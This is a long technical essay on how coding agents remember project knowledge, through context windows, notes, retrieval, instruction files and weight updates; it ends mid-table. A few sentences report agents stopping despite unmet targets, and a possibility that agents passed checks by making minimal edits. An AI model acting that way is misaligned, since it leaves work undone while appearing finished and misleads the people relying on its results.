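A codebase of 500,000 lines is large but not unusual for a company. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates a token with about four characters. If each line has 40 characters, that is about 10 tokens per line, or 5 million for the codebase. This estimate may be too low. *Gemini 3 Pro 1 Million Token Context Window Explained*, a page from a software vendor, equates a million tokens with 50,000 lines, which would bring the total to 10 million.

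No widely available model comes close to holding 5 million tokens.

| Model | Limit in tokens | Share of the codebase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (input only) | 922,000 | 18% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1,000,000 | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1,048,576 | 21% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1,300,000 | 26% |
| Grok 4.20 | 2,000,000 | 40% |

The first two figures come from the companies' own documentation, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Yang (2026), reporting for the Chinese site DoNews, notes that Gemini 4 Argon's window has to hold the input, the model's reasoning and the answer together. The last two are from LM Market Cap's *Large Context Window AI Models*, a comparison of 428 models, in which Grok 4.20 has the largest window. Companies have advertised larger windows. LLM Reference's *Concepts & capability filters* lists 10 million tokens for Llama 4 Scout and 100 million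 for a coding model that Magic announced in 2024, but it has found no provider that offers Magic's model.

An agent can still read the whole codebase in pieces at little cost. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading all 5 million tokens would cost $40. But the table and the billing report may fall in different pieces, and then the model's attention never compares them. A brute-force solution is to cut the codebase into ten parts of 500,000 tokens and load every possible pair into a million-token window, so that every line shares a window with every other line at least once. That takes 45 windows and costs about $360 at the same price, or slightly more if each window is to leave room for instructions and an answer. This method catches only conflicts between two places, and it depends on the model making good use of a completely full window.

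### How accuracy falls as the window fills

Models can attend to every token in the context window, but they don't use all of them equally well. *The Root Theorem of Context Engineering* (2026) cites early evidence from *Lost in the Middle* (2024), which found that models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of a long text. Companies have since replaced the models tested in that study, but later studies found a broader decline in performance as the text gets longer.

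The widest of these, *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Models' overall scores were on average 24.3% lower for the whole range than for lengths up to 128,000 tokens, with losses ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for a version of GLM-4.7. Some of this loss was due to missing text rather than a failure of attention, because the test cut out the middle of any input that was too long for a model's window.

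The losses also depended heavily on the task. GPT-5.2 kept nearly all its ability to learn a classification task from examples in its input, scoring 98 over the full range, but its score for retrieving particular items fell from 88 to 47. Scores on code fell less for many models, which is moderately good news for engineering. The code test combined multiple-choice questions about a codebase with bug fixes, and models' scores on it at 128,000 tokens had almost no correlation with their retrieval scores (0.07). A model's retrieval score is therefore a poor basis for judging a coding agent that uses it.

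Accuracy can drop well before a million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 percentage points. Llama 3.1 70B lost 27.7 points. Most models also became more likely to invent answers about things that did not appear in the documents, which in software engineering would be like confidently describing a function that doesn't exist.

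In *FronTalk* (2026), a test in which a user asks for successive changes to a web page, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 passed far fewer checks as the conversation grew. Claude 4 Sonnet did better when the test limited the model's context window, even to 10,000 tokens, although this result comes from only 12 conversations.

Newer models handle long contexts better but still make mistakes. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored 78.3% at a million tokens on MRCR v2, a test that hides several similar items in a long conversation and asks for a particular one. Anthropic described this as the best result among frontier models at that length. A model that misses about one in five items it is asked to find seems unlikely to catch every conflict that nobody has mentioned. Anthropic has since said that Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. That is more than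 its window holds, so the claim must be about the model combined with a harness that clears and refills the window.

If filling the context window raises costs and lowers accuracy, keeping it nearly empty may work better. Belcak and colleagues tested this on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol. They put long documents in files, let the models read selected parts, and had the harness replace long histories with summaries. On seven tests with long inputs, the models scored from 0.4 points lower to 40 points higher than when they received everything at once. As the documents grew, the agent's working history stayed roughly the same length, which suggests that answering a question usually requires only a small part of the text.

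This is the best evidence for the fast reader, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about memory. First, although the team also tried the method on real bug fixes, many of those were short. With the full history kept, the median bug fix peaked at 32,000 tokens for Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT 5.6 Sol, so half the tasks fit easily in even a modest context window. Second, the tests measured only directed retrieval, because each one set a question or task that gave the agent something to look for.

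### Cheaper forms of attention

Model designers can also change how attention works so that computation and memory use grow more slowly as the text gets longer. In sliding-window attention, a layer compares each token only with the most recent ones. Linear attention replaces the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size block of numbers, which the layer updates at each token. Reading from that block takes the same amount of computation after a million tokens as after a thousand, but the block has to store information from the whole text, so new material tends to blur or overwrite the old.

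Because of that loss, designers usually combine more efficient layers with some full-attention layers. Belcak and colleagues describe several open models built this way. Qwen 3 Coder Next has three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, for each full-attention layer. Step 3.7 Flash uses the same ratio, but its more efficient layers use a sliding window of 512 tokens. Gemma 4 31B combines full-attention layers with layers that use a 1,024-token window. MiniMax M2.7, by contrast, uses full attention throughout.

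With a ratio of three to one, only a quarter of the layers need to store keys and values for the whole text. If Llama 3.1 70B had this design, its keys and values for 5 million tokens would take up about 0.4 terabytes instead of 1.6. The remaining full-attention layers still compare every pair of tokens, so the amount of computation still rises with length. Qwen 3 Coder Next showed the steepest relative increase of the three models in the H100 test, probably because the rest of the model needs so little computation that attention accounts for most of the total.

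Sparse attention goes further by choosing which earlier parts of the text to compare. *MSA* (2026) describes a model that learns to pick relevant passages from a store of up to 100 million tokens, 20 times the size of the 500,000-line codebase. On MS MARCO, a question-answering test, the model's score fell 8.8%, from 4.02 with 16,000 tokens of stored text to 3.67 with 100 million. The score of the standard model it was based on had fallen below 1.5 by 512,000 tokens.

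So a model can keep answering questions over as much text as about 10 million lines of code. But a question in MS MARCO resembles the passage that answers it, and the selection step can use that resemblance to find the passage. Suppose instead that a faster hash table changes the iteration order, and a billing report implicitly depends on the old one. The report doesn't resemble the hash table, and if the selection step misses it, attention never compares the two, even though both are in the store.

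## Memory kept as text: notes, retrieval and summaries

A harness can keep most information outside the context window as ordinary text and load the part the model needs, without changing the model's weights. Claude Code and Codex both work this way. Newman expected this kind of addition to fall short.

Suppose a project's integration tests, which check that its parts work together, must be run with "make integration" because that command first starts a temporary database. An agent that uses the standard test command gets dozens of connection errors and may spend half an hour looking for a bug that doesn't exist before it finds the right command in a build script. That discovery will help another agent next week only if it isn't lost before the session ends, someone or something writes it down, it is still true, and the other agent sees it and acts on it.

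### Compaction and helper agents

An agent may lose a fact within hours of learning it, because the harness compacts the working history when it nears the limit of the context window. The harness asks a model to summarise the work so far, then discards the old history and continues from the task description and the summary. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, set the Qwen Code harness to do this once the history filled 60% of a 256,000-token window, or about 154,000 tokens.

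The model that writes the summary has to guess what later steps will need. A summary such as "Fixed the login bug; all tests pass" is accurate but leaves out the test command. This matters less if the agent can find the command again. It can reopen the build script, which takes some time, but if a colleague mentioned the command in the chat, the project's files may not contain it.

*When the harness decides success* (2026) makes this distinction and cites two experiments that did not. Mehta and Datta tested agents in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and found that dropping old history cut the success rate from 56.7% to 22.0%. Fan and colleagues tested coding agents and found that making removed text recoverable did not improve accuracy. A likely reason is that a coding agent can usually get information back by reopening a file or rerunning a command.

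A harness can also hide old tool results without writing a summary. *MemTrace* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with one model on 46 tasks drawn from the release histories of Python projects. The success rate rose from 47.8% to 65.2% in Codex but fell from 52.2% to 23.9% in another harness, mini-swe-agent, so a method that works in one harness can seriously hurt results in another. Developers can also train a model to summarise its own history.

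Subagents keep material out of the main agent's history from the start. The main agent describes a job in words, and the harness starts a second model, with its own context window, to do it. Only the subagent's final message goes back to the main agent. In the experiments by Gloaguen and colleagues, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5 could call subagents running a smaller model, for example to find particular files. OpenAI's *Customization* recommends subagents for "noisy or specialized tasks".

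If a helper runs the integration tests, the dozens of connection errors never enter the main agent's context window. But if the helper works out the special command and reports only that all the tests pass, the main agent doesn't learn the command either. Claude Code users can configure helpers to keep their own notes, which would preserve the command for the next helper.

### Instruction files and notes

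The simplest way to keep the fact is for a person to write it in an instruction file, a text file that the harness adds to the model's input at the start of every session. Claude Code uses CLAUDE.md, while Codex and many other agents use AGENTS.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* advises adding a line when the agent makes the same mistake a second time, or when a user types the same correction as last session.

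Claude Code starts with any instructions for the whole organisation, then adds the user's own, the project's and finally any private notes on the project. It joins these files together, so a later file doesn't replace an earlier one. It loads files in subfolders only when the agent reads something there. Codex goes from the project's top folder down to the current one and takes at most one file from each. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* says that Codex stops adding files once they total 32 KiB, roughly 8,000 tokens. The most specific files come last, so long general files can leave no room for them.

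The command can go missing at this stage for mundane reasons. Claude Code doesn't read AGENTS.md, so it won't load a line written there for Codex unless a CLAUDE.md file imports AGENTS.md. If two files give different commands, Anthropic warns that the model may pick one arbitrarily. Anthropic also recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, because models follow longer files less reliably.

An agent can also write notes for itself, as Claude Code does by default. During a session, the model saves build commands, debugging insights and other information it judges useful to a folder on the user's computer. The next session loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. The model may leave out the test command, or save it too far down the file to load automatically. Codex has a similar feature, which is off by default. OpenAI's *Memories* describes it as a local aid to recall and tells teams to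 keep rules that must always apply in AGENTS.md or other shared documentation. A colleague's agent can't read notes stored only on someone else's computer.

Notes also go out of date. If someone renames the command, the old note stays until a person or an agent corrects it. Programmers use version control to return code to any earlier state, but Ding and colleagues point out that agents' memory systems don't use it. If a team restored last month's code, its agents could still have notes that describe the newer version.

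### Finding the fact and using it

The harness can load every note when there are few, but with thousands it has to select which ones to load. A keyword search finds notes that share words with the query, so searching for "integration tests" would find the note about the command, but searching for the text of a connection error might not.

Embedding search can match texts that have no words in common. A separate model turns each note into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same for the query *q*, and the software scores each note *n* by the angle between the two lists:

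similarity(q, n) = q·n / (‖q‖ ‖n‖)

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and a score near 0 means the texts are largely unrelated. The software then adds the notes with the highest scores to the model's input. A query about an unreachable database might now find a note about starting the database first. But if the agent has mistaken the connection errors for a bug in the login code, it will search for login bugs and get notes about those. Some systems search repeatedly, so that early results can improve later queries. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) gives RepoCoder as an example.

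The model may run the standard command even when the right one is in its context window. Anthropic describes instruction files and notes as "context, not enforced configuration". To rule out the mistake, a user can install a hook, a small program that the harness runs before each tool call and that can block the standard command. OpenAI similarly recommends automatic checks to enforce the rules in AGENTS.md. These checks work whether or not the model follows the instruction, but somebody has to anticipate the mistake and program a check for it.

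### Tests of instruction files

Gloaguen and colleagues ran four models on 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and on 300 tasks from projects without such files. Compared with having no file, files written by developers improved success by 2.4% on average, while files that the agents generated themselves reduced it by 2% on the first set and 0.5% on the second. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised costs by 20% or more, because the agents ran more tests and read more of the code.

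The agents did follow the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap must come from differences in which projects use uv, but on the same tasks, agents also used project-specific tools more often with the files than without them. Overviews of the codebase, which agent developers recommend including, did not help the agents reach the relevant files sooner.

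A smaller experiment suggests why following instructions made so little difference to success. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex no instruction file, an instruction file in every prompt, or wiki pages to open when needed. Claude Code passed 53% of its runs with no file and 56% with either form of instructions. Codex did best with no file, at 59%. With only 17 tasks, the experiment could not reliably detect even a 30-point effect. When Khatri examined runs that had almost succeeded, the agents had usually lacked skill rather than information. For example, one task required software to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure.

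In one of Khatri's three projects, the file included an instruction much like the special test command, a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, 2.44 times with the file in the prompt and 1.67 times with the wiki. It finished about a quarter sooner with either the file or the wiki. This covers only five tasks, Khatri noticed the pattern only afterwards, and Codex saved no time. Still, a line about "make integration" would plausibly save time in the same way, without making the agent better at fixing the bug.

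### Learning from earlier tasks

Knowing how someone fixed a similar bug should help more than knowing a command. *VibeMemBench* (2026) tests this on 111 tasks from 90 code repositories, with records of 3,634 earlier attempts at other tasks in the same repositories. Each comparison changes the memory and keeps the model, tools, task and budget the same.

The researchers first checked that useful memories existed. They used a model to condense earlier work into short records that stated the type of bug, its cause, how the agent fixed it and a lesson for later. They gave this model each new task's description but not its solution. They then tested the records on DeepSeek V4 Flash and kept only the tasks on which a record improved its results. Finally, they gave the best record for each task to five other models, which attempted every task four times with the record and four times without it.

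| Model | Success without memory | Success with the record | Change in points | Average steps, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67.1% | 67.1% | 0.0 | 50.3, 47.6 |
| GLM-5 | 55.0% | 57.4% | +2.4 | 77.1, 66.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | 76.8% | 80.4% | +3.6 | 68.2, 61.0 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 69.8% | 74.3% | +4.5 | 56.0, 53.8 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 79.1% | 80.2% | +1.1 | 52.9, 50.6 |

Four of the five models did better with the memory, but every 95% confidence interval includes zero, so chance could explain each gain. All five took fewer steps. These benefits are modest even though the memory was chosen because it had already helped another model with the same task. Irrelevant everyday sentences slightly lowered success for all three models that received them, so extra text alone does not explain the gains.

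The researchers then tested four existing memory systems (Mem0, SimpleMem, MemoryOS and A-MEM) with three models each. Each system built and retrieved its own records from the same history. Eleven of the twelve pairings failed to beat the same model without memory. The exception, MemoryOS with GLM-5, gained 2 points, which could be chance. Mem0 lowered GLM-5's success rate by 5.5 points, the only change whose interval excluded zero.

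The researchers examined 231 cases in which memory had made a model less successful. In 69.3%, the system had found relevant history, but the record of it omitted the useful fix or buried it in a transcript. In 16.0%, the relevant history had never been stored, and in 13.4%, the model failed despite a good record. The system had picked a record unrelated to the useful history in only 1.3%. Reviews by two other models also usually found fault with the record, but often differed on whether it was the wrong record or a badly written one.

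On one task in aiohttp, a Python networking library, DeepSeek V4 Pro succeeded in all four attempts without memory and in none with a 334-line record from A-MEM. The verified record for that task was five lines long. Length itself seems to cause much of the harm. Removing lines that looked like stray instructions recovered 0.60 successful attempts per case, and removing the same number of other lines at random still recovered 0.48. For the integration tests, the equivalent mistake would be to store half an hour of connection errors with the correct command near the end.

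Memory also had little room to improve results. In 42% of the comparisons involving memory systems, the model solved the task in all four attempts without memory, so adding a record could only lower the success rate or leave it unchanged.

The memory systems retrieved one record, once, before the agent began work. That is a poor time to look for the test command, because nothing in a request to fix a login bug suggests that the tests need a database. An engineer would remember the command after seeing the connection errors. *VibeMemBench* therefore provides little evidence about memory that an agent can consult as it works. It also includes no Claude or GPT models.

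In *MemDev-Bench*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) obtained better results by separating difficult tasks from easy ones. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash in Claude Code with five memory systems. On 133 tasks that the model usually failed, it succeeded 35.3% of the time without memory and up to 42.6% with it. On 50 tasks it usually solved, success fell from 94.0% to an average of 93.3% when the memory covered a longer stretch of the project's history. The team traced 115 failures to memory. The agents tended to reuse an old fix without checking whether it suited the new problem, and most often applied it to the wrong part of the program.

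Chen and colleagues also tried giving the agent the complete record of its earlier work, in order and unsummarized. The agent then needed about 34% fewer steps, probably because summaries leave out failed attempts and test results that save work later. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that long records do harm, since A-MEM and MemoryOS supply fragments of old conversations, while Chen's agent received the whole record. On the difficult tasks, however, the longest histories raised the amount of text the model processed from 6.5 million to 32.9 million tokens per attempt, and success reached only 39.6%.

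### Keeping memory in step with the code

A project changes while an agent works on it, so something that was true an hour ago may already be wrong. Two systems from October 2026 address this problem within a single long run.

*StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adds four kinds of record to Claude Code. The first contains the current problem and the agent's best explanation of it. The second is a log of findings, edits, test results and decisions. The third lists other code, tests and documents that a change may affect, and the fourth contains warnings about approaches that have repeatedly failed. Fixed rules copy the most recent and important entries into a short working brief for the model. Before certain changes, such as altering how other code calls a function, the harness searches for everything that might depend on the code being changed.

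That search partly substitutes for spontaneous retrieval because it runs even when the model has not identified a possible problem. In the hash table example, though, the agent would still have to pick out the billing report from the other results.

Zou and colleagues tested the system with Claude Sonnet 5 on 37 chains of related bugs, with the agent working through each chain in a single run. The share of bugs it fixed rose from 35.1% to 39.5%, and leftover inconsistencies, such as outdated references, fell from 60 to 43. But regressions, where a previously passing test fails, rose from 16 to 23. Runs also used about 40% more recorded tokens and took 28% longer.

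Bug fixes rose by about an eighth and regressions by almost half. In a system that people already depend on, the added regressions outweigh the added fixes. The totals are small, though, and one edit can cause many regressions. In one example, Claude Code without the added records made a broad change, ran only the tests for the bug it was fixing and broke ten other tests. With StateHarness, the agent reran related tests, found a new failure and narrowed its change. In another case, the agent recorded that its compression results had missed their targets, noted that more work might be needed, and stopped anyway.

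*MemTrace* does more to check whether a memory is still true. When an agent completes a piece of work, the harness saves a permanent record of it, along with the state of the code and the files, functions and tests involved. It also records links between pieces of work, such as a test that confirmed an edit or a later fix that replaced an earlier one. When the context window fills up, the harness moves the full records to storage and leaves short references in the context. It restores a record only if the record is relevant to the next step, the conditions it depended on still hold, and no later record has replaced it.

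If every test passes when the agent runs "make integration", but the agent then edits code that those tests use, the harness won't restore the result as current evidence. The agent has to run the tests again. Such changes were common in the runs that Xu and colleagues analysed, where 57% of the records that referred to particular files were followed by a change to at least one of those files.

On DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks, MemTrace raised the success rate of DeepSeek V4 Flash in Codex from 35.4% to 56.6%. Saving and searching records without the links between pieces of work did not help, and success was 32.1%. Adding the links raised it to 44.2%, and adding a map of how the code's files, functions and tests relate raised it to 56.6%. The benefit of this extra structure seems to depend on the work. On the tasks from Python release histories, plain storage raised success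 from 47.8% to 65.2%, and the full system reached 69.6%.

Part of the large gain in Codex may come from a poor match between that harness and the model, because the model scored 48.7% on DeepSWE in mini-swe-agent without MemTrace. MemTrace still raised that score to 66.4%. These results are the strongest evidence in this section that memory kept as text can improve an agent's work, but they only cover memory within a single task. Xu and colleagues leave memory across sessions for future work.

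### Taking over a project

In *Take It From Here*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to Naur's example of a new team inheriting a program. They asked an agent to continue work on a project, given its files, its earlier messages and a new request. They tested six combinations of model and harness, including GPT-6 Astra in Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, on 37 requests from 7 projects. The agent succeeded only if the resulting project built correctly, passed tests of the requested change and still met earlier requirements.

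Agents given the full history, which averaged 187 messages, succeeded in 11 of 222 attempts (4.95%). When Wang and colleagues removed the messages unrelated to the request, leaving about nine messages, agents succeeded in 6 attempts (2.70%). Shortening the history did not help, but the difference is too small to show that it did harm.

A separate test asked the models to write out the requirements that should apply after each new request. None produced a completely correct answer in any of the 312 cases where they had enough information. In one case, a client asked to move a battery connector to the back of a circuit board. Opus 5.5 correctly listed the board's eight mounting holes among the existing requirements, but left them out of the updated version.

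Giving the agents the correct requirements raised success only to 8.11%, or 18 attempts, which suggests that not knowing the requirements wasn't the main obstacle. The share of projects that built correctly rose from 59% to 96%, and the share that still met earlier requirements rose from 51% to 91%. But the share that passed tests of the requested change rose only from 6.3% to 9.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble making the change even when they know exactly what it should be.

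Every project passed the first two checks before the agent touched it, so an agent could pass them by changing almost nothing. This makes the large improvements on those checks less impressive. With the correct requirements, Claude Sonnet 5 passed both checks every time but never passed the tests for the requested change. The correct requirements may have helped agents protect the existing work, or may only have led them to make smaller edits.

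The very low scores also call for some caution, because agents had 30 minutes per request and hidden tests can check details that the requirements leave open. The agents also didn't receive everything a member of the original team would have remembered. A list of requirements covers what the program must do but leaves out what Naur called its theory, a deeper understanding of the program. The experiment shows that forgotten requirements are not the main bottleneck on these tasks, but a lack of that understanding could still be.

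### The case against added-on memory

*MemTrace* improved results a great deal without changing any weights, which is hard to reconcile with the view that added-on memory cannot work at all. It also suggests that Newman had identified a real weakness, because on DeepSWE a store of searchable records was no better than the harness's ordinary context management. The gains came from connecting those records to the agent's progress and the current code. That is closer to the integrated memory he described in people, but programmers achieved it with ordinary software around an existing model, without a fundamental advance in the model itself.

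Newman's claim was narrower, that such additions would not be enough for a week-long project, and it remains open. The average DeepSWE run with MemTrace took 54 minutes in Codex, and StateHarness's bug-fixing runs took about six minutes. Agents may do far more work in that time than a person could, but these runs don't test whether notes stay accurate and useful through weeks of changes by several people. The takeover study comes closest to those conditions, and agents did poorly in it. But they failed there even with the correct requirements, and Khatri's agents failed mainly through lack of skill, so failure on a long project would not by itself show that memory was the cause.

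The command for running the integration tests is easy to remember because one sentence states it completely. An engineer who has run those tests for a year may also have a sense, built up from hundreds of cases, of which failures are worth investigating, and that is hard to put into a note. If text can't convey such knowledge, the remaining option is to change the model's weights.

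## Memory kept in the weights: learning after deployment

Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a model is deployed. An agent can learn through stored text, for example by saving a note that the test command is "make integration". It can also learn through its weights, when a training algorithm changes them or adds new ones so that the model behaves differently even with nothing extra in its context window. The agent would then run "make integration" without looking it up, just as a model can name the capital of France.

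Continual learning in weights uses the experience of a particular deployment and applies it while the work is still going on. Developers also change weights when they release a new model every few months, but they train that model for everybody, usually without any one company's private code. The difference shrinks as releases become more frequent, because a developer who retrained every night on the day's sessions would be doing something close to both.

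### The case for changing the weights

In a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he interviews AI researchers, Dwarkesh Patel argued that continual learning is important. He had spent more than a hundred hours building tools with language models to help produce the show, and the results had disappointed him.

He starts from the premise that employees are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and make small improvements with practice, and that raw intelligence matters less. He says models don't retain what they learn. When he wrote an essay with one, its suggestions were bad for the first few paragraphs and improved after he rewrote them, but the next session started without that progress.

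Patel then argues that notes can't provide this kind of learning. He imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one. No student will play well just from reading the instructions, however good they become. He also doesn't think existing reinforcement learning could solve the problem, since somebody would have to build a separate practice environment for each part of a job. He concludes that without progress on continual learning, AI could do many office tasks but would not replace most of the people who do them.

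The claim about notes is the weakest part of the argument when applied to software engineering. Patel expected text summaries to be brittle mainly outside software, which he called very text-based. In his one programming example, Claude Code undid a hard-won optimisation after compaction because the summary left out why the optimisation was there. A better summary would have prevented this. Naur's compiler team supports Patel's claim better, because they had extensive notes and still failed to understand the design.

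Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin, who founded Engram to sell learning in weights, make an argument that applies better to software. In their interview with Sequoia Capital, Biderman says the hard part of retrieval is knowing what to look for. Lin adds that a system that only searches cannot make a connection nobody asked about, and that such associations "can only happen in weights". The hash table and the billing report are an example of this problem. "Only" is too strong, because a model can also make such connections through attention, though not across a codebase too large for its context window.

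Biderman also argues that weights store information far more compactly than the keys and values that attention uses. He says one Wikipedia article can take up 80 gigabytes in a 70-billion-weight Llama model. That looks like an exaggeration, because 80 gigabytes would hold the keys and values for about 244,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 70B, far more than a typical article. But his point is sound, because the model's weights, trained on a large part of the internet, take up only about 140 gigabytes.

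### The prosaic alternative

The opposing view, often called prosaic continual learning, is that better notes, longer context windows and regular new models will make weight updates between releases unnecessary. At the end of each task, the agent writes a few short memories that it will always load, and longer documentation that it can open when needed. If a model with a million-token window keeps half of it free for work and adds 10,000 tokens of memories a day, the memories will take 50 days to fill the other half. By then a newer model may be available to take over the notes and condense them.

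Supporters of this view separate information from intelligence. Models can get company-specific information from notes, while their general ability improves with each new release. Developers can also train models to take better notes by rewarding them when their notes help a later run.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, took a position between the two in his reply to Patel's essay. He thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is similar to reinforcement learning. Models were worse at judging their own results and needed more examples, but he regarded these as differences of degree. He also thought lack of learning was not the main problem in software. In mid-2025, agents could not match a person given three hours, and he thought this was because they were bad at working as agents or were confused. Later experiments with text memory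 support this view, since agents often failed even with the right information.

In another reply, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* predicted a middle course, with weekly and later daily fine-tuning runs on data from real jobs. They called this "janky" but thought it might lead to more elegant methods within a year.

The two sides would disagree less if companies could update weights cheaply and safely. The main technical obstacle is an old problem with neural networks.

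### Catastrophic forgetting

Training adjusts a model's weights, θ, to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. One step of training on new data is

θ′ = θ − η∇L_new(θ)

where ∇L_new, the gradient, gives the direction in which the loss on the new data rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on old data changes by approximately

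L_old(θ′) − L_old(θ) ≈ −η ∇L_old(θ)·∇L_new(θ)

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative and the old loss rises. The step is computed without the old data, so nothing in it prevents this.

Suppose a model has a single weight *w*, with L_old = (w − 1)² and L_new = (w − 3)². Earlier training has left *w* at 1, so the old loss is zero. A gradient step on L_new with η = 0.25 moves *w* to 2. The new loss falls from 4 to 1, and the old loss rises from 0 to 1. The next step moves *w* to 2.5 and raises the old loss to 2.25. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training of this kind wipes out much of what a model could do before.

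The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new training. In the example, minimising both losses together would leave *w* at 2, where neither loss is at its minimum. A real model has billions of weights, and training can often find values that work for both sets of data. But the more a model has learned, the more data it has to replay, and a company that adapts somebody else's model seldom has the original training data. Other remedies penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, or leave the old weights unchanged and add new ones.

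### Fine-tuning all the weights, or a few

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, known as LoRA, freezes each original matrix of weights W and learns a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B and A are long, thin matrices. If W is 2,048 by 8,192 and the rank is 16, they have about 164,000 entries together, compared with W's 16.8 million. The trained matrices, called an adapter, are small enough to store separately for each customer, and removing them restores the original model. While the adapter is in place, the correction can still affect the response to any input, so LoRA reduces forgetting but doesn't prevent it.

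In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin (then at Meta and Berkeley), Zettlemoyer and colleagues tried to confine the change much more tightly. They replaced one of the 22 feed-forward layers in a model with 1.3 billion weights with a memory of a million slots. Feed-forward layers sit between the attention layers and process each token separately. For each token, the new layer looks up only the 32 best-matching slots for each of four heads.

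Before each update, the software counts how often the new text uses each slot and compares the counts with those for ordinary text. It then trains only the slots that are unusually active on the new text (500 in the main experiment), leaving slots that handle grammar or common knowledge unchanged.

The team trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a set of unrelated questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning, which had learned at least as many of the new facts. Part of the gap arose because the sparse method used a simpler optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, than the other two. When all three used the same optimiser, the sparse method's advantage was smaller but remained.

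*Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added such memory layers to existing pretrained models and again found little forgetting, while full fine-tuning badly damaged performance on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Both studies taught models facts, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval already works well for facts. They hoped agents would eventually improve at coding in this way but left that for later work.

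### Turning a context into weights

A model usually does better on an unfamiliar library when it has the documentation in its context window. Context distillation is meant to preserve that improvement once the documentation is removed. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers questions with the documentation in its context. Another copy, the student, answers without it, and training moves the student's predicted probabilities towards the teacher's.

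Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, have the model invent questions that the documents might help with, then train only newly added weights in the feed-forward layers. They measure learning by the share of the documents' benefit that remains when the documents are removed. If a model solved 20 problems without the documents, 60 with them, and 50 without them after training, it would have recovered 30 of the 40 extra problems, or 75%. They also measure how much of its original score the model keeps on other tests.

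The coding test covers 15 Python packages released between November 2025 and February 2026, too late for the models to have seen them. Each package has ten programming or debugging problems with executable tests. When a Qwen2.5 model learned all 15 packages together, the two versions of Cortex recovered 66% and 74% of the benefit, compared with 41% for the best of several competing distillation methods. With Cortex, the model kept 98–99% of its scores on general knowledge and other programming.

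Learning several packages at once was harder than learning one. With GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, Cortex recovered 91–93% when it trained a separate model for each package but only 45–59% when one model learned them all. The larger GPT-OSS-120B fell less, from 82–85% to 73–80%. This drop matters more than the high scores on single packages because a company's codebase may contain hundreds of internal libraries. The documentation for all 15 packages came to only 5,152 tokens, about half a percent of a million-token context window, and keeping it in context would have given the full benefit.

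Distillation did beat the context window in one case. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, Zhang and colleagues gave a Qwen2.5 model summaries of earlier experience and also trained it on successful attempts. The trained model gained about 30% more than it had with the same summaries in its context window. Of their results, this comes closest to Patel's idea that models learn more from practice than from notes, though the training examples also contained more than the summaries did.

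To test learning over time, researchers taught a 14-billion-weight model 50 facts in sequence while replaying earlier questions. The better version of Cortex ended with 88.9% of the benefit and 99.8% of the original performance on other tests. Older methods for editing facts did far worse. With four of them, 86–91% of the final model's answers got stuck in repetition or ran to the length limit. Fifty facts is very few, and the sequential experiment did not include code.

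A related method, Cartridges, leaves the model's weights unchanged. It trains a compact set of keys and values to stand in for those of a long document, and the harness loads them like a saved context. A person can't read them because they are numbers rather than text.

### Learning a codebase

*Code2LoRA* (Hotsko, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared storing knowledge of a project in a model's weights with retrieving it. The researchers collected 604 Python repositories and had a small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, complete assertions, the lines in a test that state the expected result. To fill in the correct value, the model needs to work out what the project's code does.

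One approach was to train a separate LoRA adapter for each repository. Another was to train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce an adapter directly from a numerical summary of a repository. The hypernetwork needs a lot of initial training, but can then make an adapter for a new repository in a single pass. The table shows how often the model gave exactly the right value.

| Method | Repositories used in training | New repositories |
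|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.8% | 45.7% |
| Retrieval of three passages | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Code that the test file depends on, added to the input | 50.0% | 49.1% |
| One LoRA adapter for all repositories | 50.4% | 47.4% |
| Full fine-tuning on all repositories | 55.9% | 51.4% |
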